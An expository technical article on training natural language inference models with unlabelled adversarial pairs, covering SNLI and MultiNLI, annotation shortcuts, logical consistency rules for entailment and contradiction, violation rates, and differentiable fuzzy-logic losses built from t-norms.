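# Unsupervised adversarial training for natural language inference models

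## Natural language inference and training without labelled attacks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of working out what one sentence, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. A model labels each pair as entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, or neutral if it could be either. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," because a dog cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," because the dogs may not be puppies and there may be no stick.

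Unsupervised adversarial training is a group of methods for making NLI models more reliable by training them on difficult, unlabelled sentence pairs. These methods need a way for the model to learn from a pair without being given the right answer.

The example about dogs comes from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions, without seeing the photos, and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. They produced 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times more than any earlier corpus of this type. About a tenth of the pairs then received labels from four more workers each. People sometimes disagreed about the right label. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, but all five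 agreed in only 58%.

They also depend on the convention that both sentences are about the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. This assumption is mostly safe in SNLI because each worker was describing a single scene. Any logical rule about contradiction depends on it too.

Captions describe what a camera can see, so SNLI has very little about time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to fill that gap. Its 433,000 pairs cover ten genres, including phone calls, travel guides, government reports and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five, and the "mismatched" test set on the other five. MultiNLI was much harder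 than SNLI. When trained and tested on the same corpus, ESIM, one of the best neural networks of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.3% on matched MultiNLI.

A neural NLI model does not output a bare label. It computes three scores for a pair, one per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores $x_1, x_2, x_3$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}+e^{x_3}}$$

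For example, scores of 2 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Here the loss is 0.17 if the correct label is entailment and 3.17 if it is contradiction. Ordinary training cannot use an unlabelled pair because computing this loss requires the correct label.

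### High scores and shortcuts

A model can do well on these datasets without doing the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only one should in principle do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. Their classifier was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI.

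The clues come from the habits of people writing thousands of sentences quickly. To contradict a caption, workers used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity. For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". Some of these habits probably come from the instructions, where the sample answers for the dogs in the field included "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

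Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), a standard NLI network that reads both sentences, scored 84.7% on SNLI overall, 92.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones. The hard-pair score is still about twice what guessing would give, so DAM had some real ability at the task, but its overall score overstated that ability.

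Other shortcuts involve the premise. Among pairs whose hypothesis only reuses words from the premise, 2,158 were entailments and 261 were not, according to a count reproduced in Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro's survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap will usually be right. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test set of pairs chosen to catch models using that shortcut. For ANLI, people wrote hypotheses to fool a model. Nie, Williams and colleagues found in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) that RoBERTa, a strong pretrained language model, scored 92.6% on SNLI but 31.1% on ANLI after training on SNLI and MultiNLI.

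Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not obviously help. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, an earlier pretrained model, was right on 86–96% of the resulting pairs, compared with 72% for SNLI. GPT-4 often wrote "swimming in a pool" as a contradiction, and the phrase occurs more than 10,000 times in the training split of the GPT-4 dataset, which has 133,629 pairs. These are older models and their output was deliberately left unfiltered, so a more careful pipeline could do better.

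### Why a changed sentence loses its label

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that expose a model's weaknesses and adding them to the training data. It began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a way to make such changes with little computation. The method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's loss, then moves every pixel a tiny step in the harmful direction. In a demonstration on an image classifier, the step was about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. Training on a mixture of clean and altered images reduced one network's error rate on altered handwritten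 digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Adversarial training on images needs no new human labels. An image of a 3 with invisible noise added still shows a 3, so it keeps the original label. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points".

Any change to a word in a sentence is visible, and one change can be enough to alter the correct label. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) gives an example. The premise is "A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest," and the hypothesis is "A pair of siblings are on a bridge." The premise entails the hypothesis, since every footbridge is a bridge. Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" between the sentences makes the pair neutral, since not every bridge is a footbridge. The old label is now wrong, and the researchers had to label pairs like this by hand.

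The models they tested often missed the difference. ESIM was right on 89.8% of the original pairs but only 31.5% of the swapped pairs whose label had changed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton saw something similar in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), where they paid people to make small edits that change the label. For example, deleting "while camping" from "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" turned a neutral hypothesis into an entailed one. BERT, trained on the original pairs, lost more than 30 points of accuracy when the premises were edited this way.

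So an NLI model can fail by changing its answer when the meaning has stayed the same, or by keeping its answer when the meaning has changed. Copying the old label onto every altered pair may help with the first failure, but it would train the model to make the second.

Automatic tools are not very good at finding edits that preserve meaning, such as synonyms. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested a range of attack programs for *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), on MultiNLI among other datasets, and discarded around 90% of what the programs produced. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples for reasons that don't show the label was wrong, such as failing to fool other models or changing too many words. Human annotators could not agree on 30–40% of the remaining examples, and another 20–30% had acquired a different label, so roughly half or more of those that passed the filters were unsafe to train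 on with the old label. Word-level attacks still alter the meaning so often that *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) restricts its text attacks to changes of individual characters.

### A signal from the model's own answers

Minervini and Riedel found a way round the missing labels in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (2018). Instead of asking whether one answer is right, they ask whether several answers could all be right together. Consider three sentences:

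- The girl plays.
- The girl plays with a ball.
- The girl plays with a red ball.

Suppose a model predicts that "red ball" entails "ball" and that "ball" entails "The girl plays", but that "red ball" does not entail "The girl plays". Entailment is transitive, so at least one of these predictions is wrong.

Anybody who reads the three sentences can see which answer is wrong, but the argument uses only the pattern of the model's answers. A computer can therefore run the same check on millions of sentences without a person labelling any of them. The check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one to fix.

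A consistency rule is a statement that links a model's answers in this way, and a violation is a group of sentences on which the answers break the rule. Violations are common even in accurate models. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019), Li, Gupta and colleagues tested a BERT model that scored about 90% on SNLI. They examined unlabelled triples where, by the model's own answers, the first sentence entailed the second and the second contradicted the third. The first sentence must then contradict the third, but the model did not predict this contradiction in about 46% of these triples.

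Much newer and more capable models have the same trouble, at least on logic questions. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the basic questions right, but its answers were consistent across rewordings for only 60.3% of the 350 question families. Turning on its reasoning mode raised that to 85.4%. Scale alone does not reliably fix the problem, since the larger models compared in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) do not always do better than the smaller ones on several kinds of consistency.

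### What "unsupervised" covers

"Unsupervised" here describes only the adversarial pairs, which have no human labels. The model itself has usually learned the task from SNLI or MultiNLI, which contain hundreds of thousands of human labels, and it normally keeps training on that data alongside the unlabelled pairs. The labels are still needed because a model could satisfy the girl-and-ball rule perfectly by answering "neutral" to every pair of different sentences, and only labelled data penalises that.

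Testing usually requires human annotators as well. To test whether their training had helped, Minervini and Riedel picked the SNLI test pairs on which a model was most inconsistent and added a copy of each with its two sentences swapped. The original pairs already had SNLI labels, but the researchers had to label the swapped pairs by hand.

With no human label on the adversarial pair, the training signal has to come from somewhere else, and there are three main candidates:

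- **Rules.** The model pays a penalty when its answers on related pairs break a consistency rule. This depends on the rule really being true of the labels.
- **Smoothness.** The model pays a penalty when a very slight change to its input moves its answer. The change is usually to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, where steps as small as those in image attacks are possible. The model's answer before the change serves as the reference, whether or not it was correct.
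- **Pseudo-labels.** Another model supplies the label, and training treats it much like a human one.

The reliability of a pseudo-label depends on the model that produced it. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each of their sources by hand, comparing their own judgement with the label each hypothesis was meant to fit. They agreed with the label for 94.3% of GPT-4's pairs, 92.7% of SNLI's human-written pairs and 77.0% of pairs from PaLM 2, an older Google model. GPT-4's labels were about as good as SNLI's, but they could be guessed from the hypothesis alone far more often.

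For the rule-based methods, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose consistency rules that follow from the meanings of the three labels.
2. Turn each rule into an inconsistency loss, a number computed from the model's probabilities that grows as the model breaks the rule more badly.
3. Search for sentences that make this loss large, by picking them from existing text, editing them or generating new ones.
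4. Train the model on these sentences and on ordinary labelled data together.
5. Count the remaining violations, and separately measure accuracy on human-labelled pairs, including harder test sets that other people built without reference to the training method.

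## Choosing rules that the model's answers must obey

A consistency rule helps training only if the correct labels satisfy it. A false rule penalises a model for correct answers, and the mistake can easily go unnoticed because nobody checks the unlabelled pairs by hand.

### Eight rules, four of them independent

Write E(a, b) when the model answers that sentence a entails sentence b, C(a, b) when it answers contradiction and N(a, b) when it answers neutral. Minervini and Riedel used five rules, which are meant to hold for any sentences:

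1. E(a, a). Every sentence entails itself.
2. If C(a, b), then C(b, a). Contradiction is symmetric.
3. If E(a, b), then not C(b, a). Entailment rules out contradiction in the reverse direction.
4. If N(a, b), then not C(b, a). Neutral rules it out too.
5. If E(a, b) and E(b, c), then E(a, c). Entailment is transitive.

Li and colleagues kept symmetry and combined it with four rules about groups of three sentences. One of the four is transitivity. The other three are new:

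6. If E(a, b) and C(b, c), then C(a, c).
7. If N(a, b) and E(b, c), then not C(a, c).
8. If N(a, b) and C(b, c), then not E(a, c).

In the example for rule 6, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin," which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin." The first sentence must therefore contradict the third, but a popular NLI model of the time missed this.

The two rules that start from a neutral pair are less obvious. If a is neutral towards b, there is some situation in which both are true. If b entails c, then c is also true in that situation, so a does not contradict c. If b contradicts c, then c is false in that situation while a is true, so a does not entail c.

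Several of these rules repeat one another, because an NLI model gives each ordered pair exactly one label. Suppose a model breaks rule 3 by answering E(a, b) and C(b, a). Symmetry would then require C(a, b), but the model has already labelled that pair E. So a model that always obeys symmetry also obeys rule 3, and the same argument with N in place of E gives rule 4. Conversely, rules 3 and 4 together imply symmetry, because when a model answers C(b, a) they exclude E(a, b) and N(a, b), leaving only C(a, b).

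Rules 7 and 8 also follow from the others. For rule 7, suppose N(a, b), E(b, c) and C(a, c). Symmetry gives C(c, a), rule 6 then gives C(b, a), and symmetry gives C(a, b), which clashes with N(a, b). A similar argument proves rule 8. A model that obeyed self-entailment, symmetry, transitivity and rule 6 on all sentences would therefore obey all eight.

The redundant rules are still useful when a program checks each pair in only one order. Minervini and Riedel checked the SNLI pairs with the premise first. Symmetry alone would have missed every pair that the model labeled a contradiction only when the sentences were swapped, but rules 3 and 4 catch those.

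### What the labels have to mean

SNLI's instructions asked annotators for sentences that were "definitely" true, "might be" true or were "definitely" false. Whether the rules hold depends on what those words mean. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) set out three readings of the labels and complain that researchers often borrow rules from logic without saying which logic.

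The first reading uses the material conditional of elementary logic, $a \rightarrow b$, which depends only on the actual facts and is true whenever a is false or b is true. On this reading, a entails b if $a \rightarrow b$, and a contradicts b if $a \rightarrow \neg b$, where $\neg$ means "not". No pair can then be neutral, because at least one of the two formulas is always true. Both are true if a is false, and exactly one is true if a is true, since b is either true or false. About a third of SNLI's labels are neutral, so the labels cannot mean this.

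The strict conditional covers every possible situation instead of only the actual one. Under it, a entails b if b is true in every possible situation where a is true, written $\square(a \rightarrow b)$, and a contradicts b if b is false in every such situation, written $\square(a \rightarrow \neg b)$. The pair is neutral if both sentences are true in some possible situation and a is true but b is false in another. These definitions match the instructions much better, but they oddly imply that an impossible premise, such as "The man is taller than himself", both entails and contradicts every sentence, because it is true in no possible situation.

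The last reading adds to the strict conditional the condition that the premise must be possible. Entailment becomes $\lozenge a \wedge \square(a \rightarrow b)$, and contradiction gets the same extra condition. An impossible premise is then neutral towards everything, and every pair has exactly one label. Blanck and colleagues think this reading suits SNLI best, because each premise is a caption of a real photo and so describes something that can happen.

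Their analysis gives these results for the eight rules:

| Rule | Material conditional | Strict conditional | Strict, with a possible premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. E(a, a) | holds | holds | only if a is possible |
| 2. C(a, b) gives C(b, a) | holds | holds | fails if a is possible and b is impossible |
| 3. E(a, b) rules out C(b, a) | only if a is true | only if a is possible | holds |
| 4. N(a, b) rules out C(b, a) | never applies | holds | fails if a is impossible and b is possible |
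| 5. E, E gives E | holds | holds | holds |
| 6. E, C gives C | holds | holds | holds |
| 7. N, E rules out C | never applies | holds | holds |
| 8. N, C rules out E | never applies | holds | holds |

The two strict readings differ only over impossible sentences. If every sentence describes something that could happen, all eight rules hold on both readings. Symmetry can fail on the last reading when a sentence is impossible. For example, the premise "A man is standing" contradicts the hypothesis "A man is taller than himself" because the two can never be true together. If they are swapped, the premise is impossible, so the pair becomes neutral on that reading.

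Crowd workers describing photos presumably wrote few sentences that are false in every possible situation, but every false mathematical statement is. The premise "7 is prime" contradicts the hypothesis "7 is even", but if the two were swapped, the pair would be neutral on the last reading. Symmetry would therefore fail for nearly every contradiction in mathematics. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) largely avoid the problem by treating mathematical concepts as black boxes, so that annotators judge a pair from its wording and use as little knowledge as possible of what the terms mean.

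Some rules that look just as natural are false on any sensible reading. One, which Blanck and colleagues trace to a 2022 benchmark, is that if a entails b and a contradicts c, then b contradicts c. Let a be "The girl plays with a red ball." It entails b, "The girl plays," and contradicts c, "The girl plays without a ball," but b does not contradict c. Training on this rule would teach a model to predict contradictions where there are none.

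### Testing the rules on a trained model

Blanck and colleagues also tried to determine which reading a model learns from SNLI. They took SNLI pairs (a, b), had a language model write new hypotheses c for b, and recombined the sentences into new pairs such as (b, a) and (a, c). They tested a RoBERTa-based model that they had trained on SNLI with 75,000 of its pairs replaced by generated ones. The main results cover only cases where the model had labelled the original pairs correctly.

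The model answered "contradiction" again for 79.5% of the 3,023 reversed contradictions, "neutral" for 20.1% and "entailment" for 0.4%. On the last reading, a contradiction guarantees only that the reversed pair is not an entailment, and 99.6% of the answers are consistent with this. Blanck and colleagues count this result, and similar ones for some other rules, in favour of that reading.

This is fairly weak evidence. Ruling out one of three labels is much easier than naming the right one, so the higher score is no surprise. The readings also differ on a reversed contradiction only when the original hypothesis is impossible, and most of the failures do not seem to be like that. The researchers read 50 of the pairs that had turned neutral. In 25 of them, the premise had a phrase like "the man" and the hypothesis had "a man", a pattern found in only eight of 50 contradictions that the model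 reversed correctly. Another seven of the neutral pairs could pass as neutral in both directions, three had an explicit "not" in the premise, and one had a premise in the imperative.

An SNLI pair shows why articles matter. The premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country," and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping." In this order, "the man" is naturally the inspector, and all five annotators chose contradiction. In the reverse order, a reader learns that the man is sleeping and then that *a* man inspects a uniform, which sounds like a second man. One man can sleep while another inspects a uniform, so the sentences no longer seem to contradict each other. Contradiction is symmetric here as long as both sentences describe the same man, but readers have to work out whether they do.

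The 79.5% also depends on which model wrote the extra training pairs. With pairs from Llama 3.3 rather than a version of DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose to 87.3%.

The same model's answers obeyed the three-sentence rules far more often, 96.8% of the time for transitivity, 98.3% for rule 6, 97.0% for rule 7 and 99.7% for rule 8. This is probably partly because the model tends to repeat whatever label a hypothesis had in its original pair, as Blanck and colleagues noticed. For example, when a entails b and contradicts c, b need not contradict c, as in the example of the girl with the red ball, but the model still answered "contradiction" for 82.1% of such pairs. A sentence written to contradict something often looks like a contradiction whatever its premise, so a model can obey rule 6 without working out how the three sentences relate.

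Human judgements do not always obey these rules either. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, including 20 pairs (a, c) at the ends of a chain. For five of these pairs, they agreed on a label that the rules excluded. In one, the premise was "One man, shirtless, and a woman, clothed, jumping in the water," and the hypothesis was "They are completely dry." The rules required a contradiction, but the researchers chose neutral. With only 20 chains, the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

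The researchers attributed nearly all such mismatches to the meaning of a word or to how plausible the hypothesis was. In practice, SNLI's annotators accept a hypothesis as entailed when it is very likely, but one sentence can make a second very likely, and the second a third, without the first making the third likely. Someone might accept that "A penguin stands on a rock" entails "A bird stands on a rock", and that this entails "An animal that can fly stands on a rock", but nobody should accept that the first sentence entails the third.

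### The same-scene convention

SNLI's labels assume that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues recognized that both making and dropping this assumption cause problems. If the sentences can describe different scenes, only sweeping claims produce contradictions, such as a statement that something never happens and a report that it did. But under SNLI's assumption, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both. The assumption is more natural for captions, since a worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can assume it is the only dog around.

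Unrelated captions may count as contradictions. All five annotators said that "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road." Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, point out that the pair is probably neutral unless both events happen on the same road. In the test set that Minervini and Riedel built from SNLI, a caption about a man walking through a train station and one about two boys skateboarding count as contradicting each other.

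The rules hold under this convention as long as it covers every sentence in the group. If two captions describe one scene, swapping them doesn't change that. A rule about three sentences needs all three to share the scene, so it can fail when a reader assumes a shared scene for one pair but not for the next. "A man is asleep in a hospital bed" entails "A man is asleep," which contradicts "A man is running a marathon" if there is only one man. But a reader who sees only the hospital and marathon sentences may well imagine two men and choose neutral, which violates rule 6.

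People do switch assumptions in this way. In *Correcting Contradictions* (2017), Kalouli, Real and de Paiva examined SICK, an older set of 9,840 pairs that also came from captions, and found 611 pairs that annotators labeled a contradiction in only one order. In the other order, 603 of these were labeled neutral and eight were labeled entailment. Each annotator had judged a pair in a single order, with no instructions about whether the sentences shared a subject. One of the problem pairs describes a fearful little boy on a climbing wall and a fearful little boy on the ground, which is a contradiction only if they are the same boy.

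To correct the labels, Kalouli and colleagues assumed that two sentences describe the same scene only if each makes a single simple claim and the two are close in meaning. Under this rule, a sentence about a man getting off a car contradicts one about a man getting into a car. They admit that "close in meaning" is hard to define.

The convention causes more harm when a model is used on text other than captions. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,143 pairs, each with a factual claim and a sentence from Wikipedia that might be about something else. A T5 model that they trained on SNLI identified 94% of the true contradictions, but only 8.4% of the pairs it called contradictions really were. The researchers deliberately made the benchmark hard by choosing pairs on which another NLI model had already answered "entailment" or "contradiction". The result still shows a danger for rule-based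 training, because a model that wrongly calls an unrelated pair a contradiction in one order and correctly calls it neutral in the other can satisfy symmetry by answering "contradiction" both times.

### Counting violations

Li and colleagues defined two rates for measuring how often a model breaks a rule. The global violation rate $\rho$ is the share of all examples on which the rule fails. The conditional violation rate $\tau$ counts only examples where the "if" part of the rule holds:

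$$\rho = \frac{\text{examples that break the rule}}{\text{all examples}} \qquad \tau = \frac{\text{examples that break the rule}}{\text{examples where the "if" part holds}}$$

An example is two or three sentences, depending on the rule. With several rules, an example counts as a violation if it breaks any of them, and the denominator of $\tau$ includes it if the "if" part of any rule holds.

The two rates can look very different. Li and colleagues ran BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, on 100,000 groups of three photo captions and got these figures:

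| Rule | Global rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5. E, E gives E | 0.7% | 16.0% |
| 6. E, C gives C | 1.8% | 49.6% |
| 7. N, E rules out C | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| 8. N, C rules out E | 1.0% | 9.3% |

The model breaks rule 6 in fewer than 2% of all groups because the rule's "if" part rarely holds for random captions. When it does hold, the model breaks the rule about half the time. Pooling the four rules hides this, since the pooled conditional rate is only about 15%. A model can also lower the global rate, which counts all groups, simply by making the "if" part true less often.

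For symmetry, published rates range from about 10% to about 60%. Minervini and Riedel took the SNLI training pairs that a model called contradictions and counted how many stopped being contradictions after a swap. ESIM failed on 9.84%, DAM on 16.70% and cBiLSTM, an older recurrent network, on 46.17%. Li and colleagues reported about 60% for BERT on random pairs of captions. In de Paiva and colleagues' test of large language models on mathematical sentences, 49 of 495 contradictions were not symmetric. (They describe the total as five times 93, which would be 465, but the rate is about a tenth either way.)

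It would be wrong to conclude that BERT is six times less consistent than ESIM. For one thing, the studies use different denominators. Minervini and Riedel start from pairs where the original order gives a contradiction. Li and colleagues include every pair where either order does, which brings in more failures. The published counts allow both calculations for the older models and for one of the BERT runs:

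| Model | Sentence pairs | Contradictions in the original order that fail when swapped | Pairs with a contradiction in one order only, among pairs with one in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI training pairs | 9.8% | 20.4% |
| DAM | SNLI training pairs | 16.7% | 32.8% |
| cBiLSTM | SNLI training pairs | 46.2% | 59.5% |
| BERT | random caption pairs | 42.7% | 60.0% |

So a contradiction that BERT finds has roughly a 43% chance of failing in reverse, and the 60% figure answers a slightly different question.

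Even with the same formula, the sentences differ too much for a fair comparison. ESIM, DAM and cBiLSTM had trained on the SNLI pairs in their original order, and a worker had written each hypothesis to fit a particular label. Nobody wrote the random captions to go together, so whether two of them contradict each other often depends entirely on the same-scene convention. De Paiva and colleagues started from contradictions that people trained in mathematics had written carefully to avoid unclear references. The results for rule 6 show how much such choices matter. BERT broke it in 49.6% of the random groups where it applied, while Blanck and colleagues' model broke it in 1.7% of cases, on chains where a language model had written the last sentence to contradict the middle one.

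Comparisons within one study are safer. On the same random captions, BERT had a symmetry violation rate of 59.6%, averaged over three runs, and a less accurate LSTM network had a rate of 53.6%, so the more accurate model was, if anything, slightly less consistent. Extra labels also did little to reduce BERT's violations, since its rate was 62.4% with 5% of the labelled training data and nearly as high with all of it.

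Much newer models also differ widely in consistency. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4-mini was often inconsistent, while GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers on 86.6% of the question families and the reasoning model o4-mini on 96.9%.

### Which rules to use on which data

For captions of a single scene, as in SNLI, symmetry and rule 6 are the best rules to start with. Both are sound for any sentence that a photo could illustrate, and models break them often enough to learn from the violations. Rules 3 and 4 add nothing if the program already checks symmetry in both orders. It makes sense to fix the articles before swapping a pair, so that "the man" does not come before "a man". Otherwise, training may penalize the model for reasonably guessing that there are two men.

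The rules that are hardest to dispute tend to teach a model the least, because models often obey them already. DAM broke self-entailment, the rule that every sentence entails itself, for only 0.09% of SNLI's sentences and ESIM for 1.00%, though cBiLSTM broke it for 23.76%. Large language models broke it in 3 of de Paiva and colleagues' 2,312 trials. Under a weakened form of symmetry, if a premise contradicts a hypothesis, the hypothesis cannot entail the premise. This version avoids the worry about impossible hypotheses, but Blanck and colleagues' model already obeyed it 99.6% of the time.

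Transitivity and rule 6 both need strict entailments. Deleting details from a sentence often produces them. For example, "The girl plays with a red ball" strictly entails "The girl plays with a ball." Merely likely entailments are risky, and the risk grows with each link in a chain of inferences.

Captions of different photos first need a convention for whether unrelated captions count as contradictions or as neutral. Symmetry holds under either convention, provided the choice is the same in both orders. The three-sentence rules are less reliable for these captions, because they require a reader to imagine three unrelated photos as one scene.

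With retrieved documents, news or fact-checking, the rules should apply only to sentences that clearly concern the same people, place and time. Word overlap is a crude way to check this. Chen and colleagues removed entailments and contradictions from their training data when shared words made up at most 15% of the distinct words in the pair. On their benchmark, the share of predicted contradictions that were correct rose from 15.8% to 20.3%, so most were still wrong.

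For mathematics and formal logic, all eight rules are safe if the labels don't depend on what the terms mean. If the labels depend on knowing the mathematics, false statements become impossible premises, and a model that must give one label per pair has no good way to obey symmetry on them. It is better to leave those statements out of the rule-based training.

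## Turning a broken rule into a training loss

A program can easily check whether a model's answers break a rule, but the result of the check cannot train the model. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.94 for a pair of sentences in one order and 0.02 in the other. Raising the 0.02 to 0.03 would be progress, but the model's answers would stay the same, and so would the number of violations. The slope of the violation count is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction in which to move the weights. A yes-or-no check also treats slight and severe violations alike.

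The solution is to state the rules in terms of the model's probabilities, which change smoothly with its weights. We write $p_E(a,b)$, $p_C(a,b)$ and $p_N(a,b)$ for the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral when a is the premise and b the hypothesis.

### The 2018 loss: a difference of probabilities

Minervini and Riedel read "if A, then B" as a demand that B be at least as probable as A. Their inconsistency loss is the amount by which B falls short:

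$$[\,p(\text{if}) - p(\text{then})\,]_+ \qquad \text{where } [x]_+ = \max(0, x)$$

For symmetry, the loss is $[p_C(a,b) - p_C(b,a)]_+$, which is 0.94 − 0.02 = 0.92 for the pair above. Swapping the two sentences gives a loss of zero, and adding the losses for both orders gives the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Self-entailment has no "if" part, so the probability of that part is set to 1 and the loss is $1 - p_E(a,a)$. If a rule contains "not", the probability of the negated statement is one minus the probability of the original statement.

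Transitivity has two conditions, E(a, b) and E(b, c), so it also needs a number for "and". Logicians use a t-norm for this. A t-norm is a function T that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a third. The order and grouping of the inputs must make no difference, raising an input must never lower the result, and T(1, x) must equal x. Every t-norm agrees with ordinary "and" when the inputs are 0 or 1, but t-norms differ in between. Three are common:

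| t-norm | A and B | If A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(x, y)$ | 1 if $x \le y$, otherwise $y$ |
| Product | $xy$ | $\min(1, y/x)$ |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, x+y-1)$ | $\min(1, 1-x+y)$ |

Here x and y are the degrees of truth of A and B. The last column follows from the middle one because the truth of "if A, then B" is the largest z for which T(z, x) is no greater than y. With the product t-norm, for example, the largest z satisfying $zx \le y$ is $y/x$, capped at 1.

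Minervini and Riedel use the Gödel minimum for "and", so their loss for transitivity is

$$[\,\min(p_E(a,b),\, p_E(b,c)) - p_E(a,c)\,]_+$$

The 2018 loss, however, uses Łukasiewicz's "if" rather than Gödel's, as van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) point out in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, because one minus $\min(1, 1-x+y)$ is exactly $[x-y]_+$. Li and colleagues object to the Gödel t-norm because its "if" jumps from 1 to y when x passes y, but the 2018 loss avoids this jump by mixing Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's operators.

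### The 2019 loss: a difference of logarithms

Li and colleagues use the product t-norm throughout. A rule that must hold for every pair in a dataset joins one condition per pair with "and", so its truth value is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is much easier to minimise.

Symmetry in both directions gives each pair two factors:

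$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_C(b,a)}{p_C(a,b)}\right) \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{p_C(a,b)}{p_C(b,a)}\right)$$

One of these ratios is always at least 1, so its factor is capped at 1 and drops out. Minus the logarithm of the other is

$$|\log p_C(a,b) - \log p_C(b,a)|$$

For the three-sentence rules, the two conditions multiply, so their logarithms add. The cap at 1 becomes a floor at 0. Rules 5 to 8 then give one term each:

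$$[\log p_E(a,b) + \log p_E(b,c) - \log p_E(a,c)]_+$$
$$[\log p_E(a,b) + \log p_C(b,c) - \log p_C(a,c)]_+$$
$$[\log p_N(a,b) + \log p_E(b,c) - \log(1 - p_C(a,c))]_+$$
$$[\log p_N(a,b) + \log p_C(b,c) - \log(1 - p_E(a,c))]_+$$

The loss for a group of three sentences is the sum of these four terms.

Ordinary training is a special case of this construction. A labelled pair can be written as a rule whose "if" part always holds and whose "then" part is that the model gives the pair its annotated label. Because the "if" part has probability 1, the truth of the rule is the probability of the correct label, and minus its logarithm is the cross-entropy loss. Labelled pairs and consistency rules therefore contribute the same kind of loss term, and training can add these terms with a weight on each. The difference form, which *Logically Consistent Loss for Visual Question Answering* (2020) derives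 from the Łukasiewicz t-norm, would also work on labelled pairs, where the loss is one minus the probability of the correct label. If that probability is 0.04, the difference loss is 0.96, while the cross-entropy is about 3.2.

### The two losses on the same answers

The last column below uses Łukasiewicz for "and" as well as "if". For symmetry this changes nothing, because the rule has no "and".

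| Rule and probabilities | 2018 loss | 2019 loss | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: 0.94 and 0.02 | 0.92 | 3.85 | 0.92 |
| Symmetry: 0.94 and 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Symmetry: 0.02 and 0.001 | 0.019 | 3.00 | 0.019 |
| Transitivity: 0.96, 0.93, then 0.02 | 0.91 | 3.80 | 0.87 |
| Transitivity: 0.50, 0.50, then 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The two losses disagree most in the third row. The model gives contradiction a low probability in both orders, so its answers obey symmetry and the 2018 loss is close to zero. The 2019 loss is nearly as large as for the clear violation in the first row, because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and 0.02 is 20 times 0.001. The log form therefore heavily penalizes many pairs that don't need fixing.

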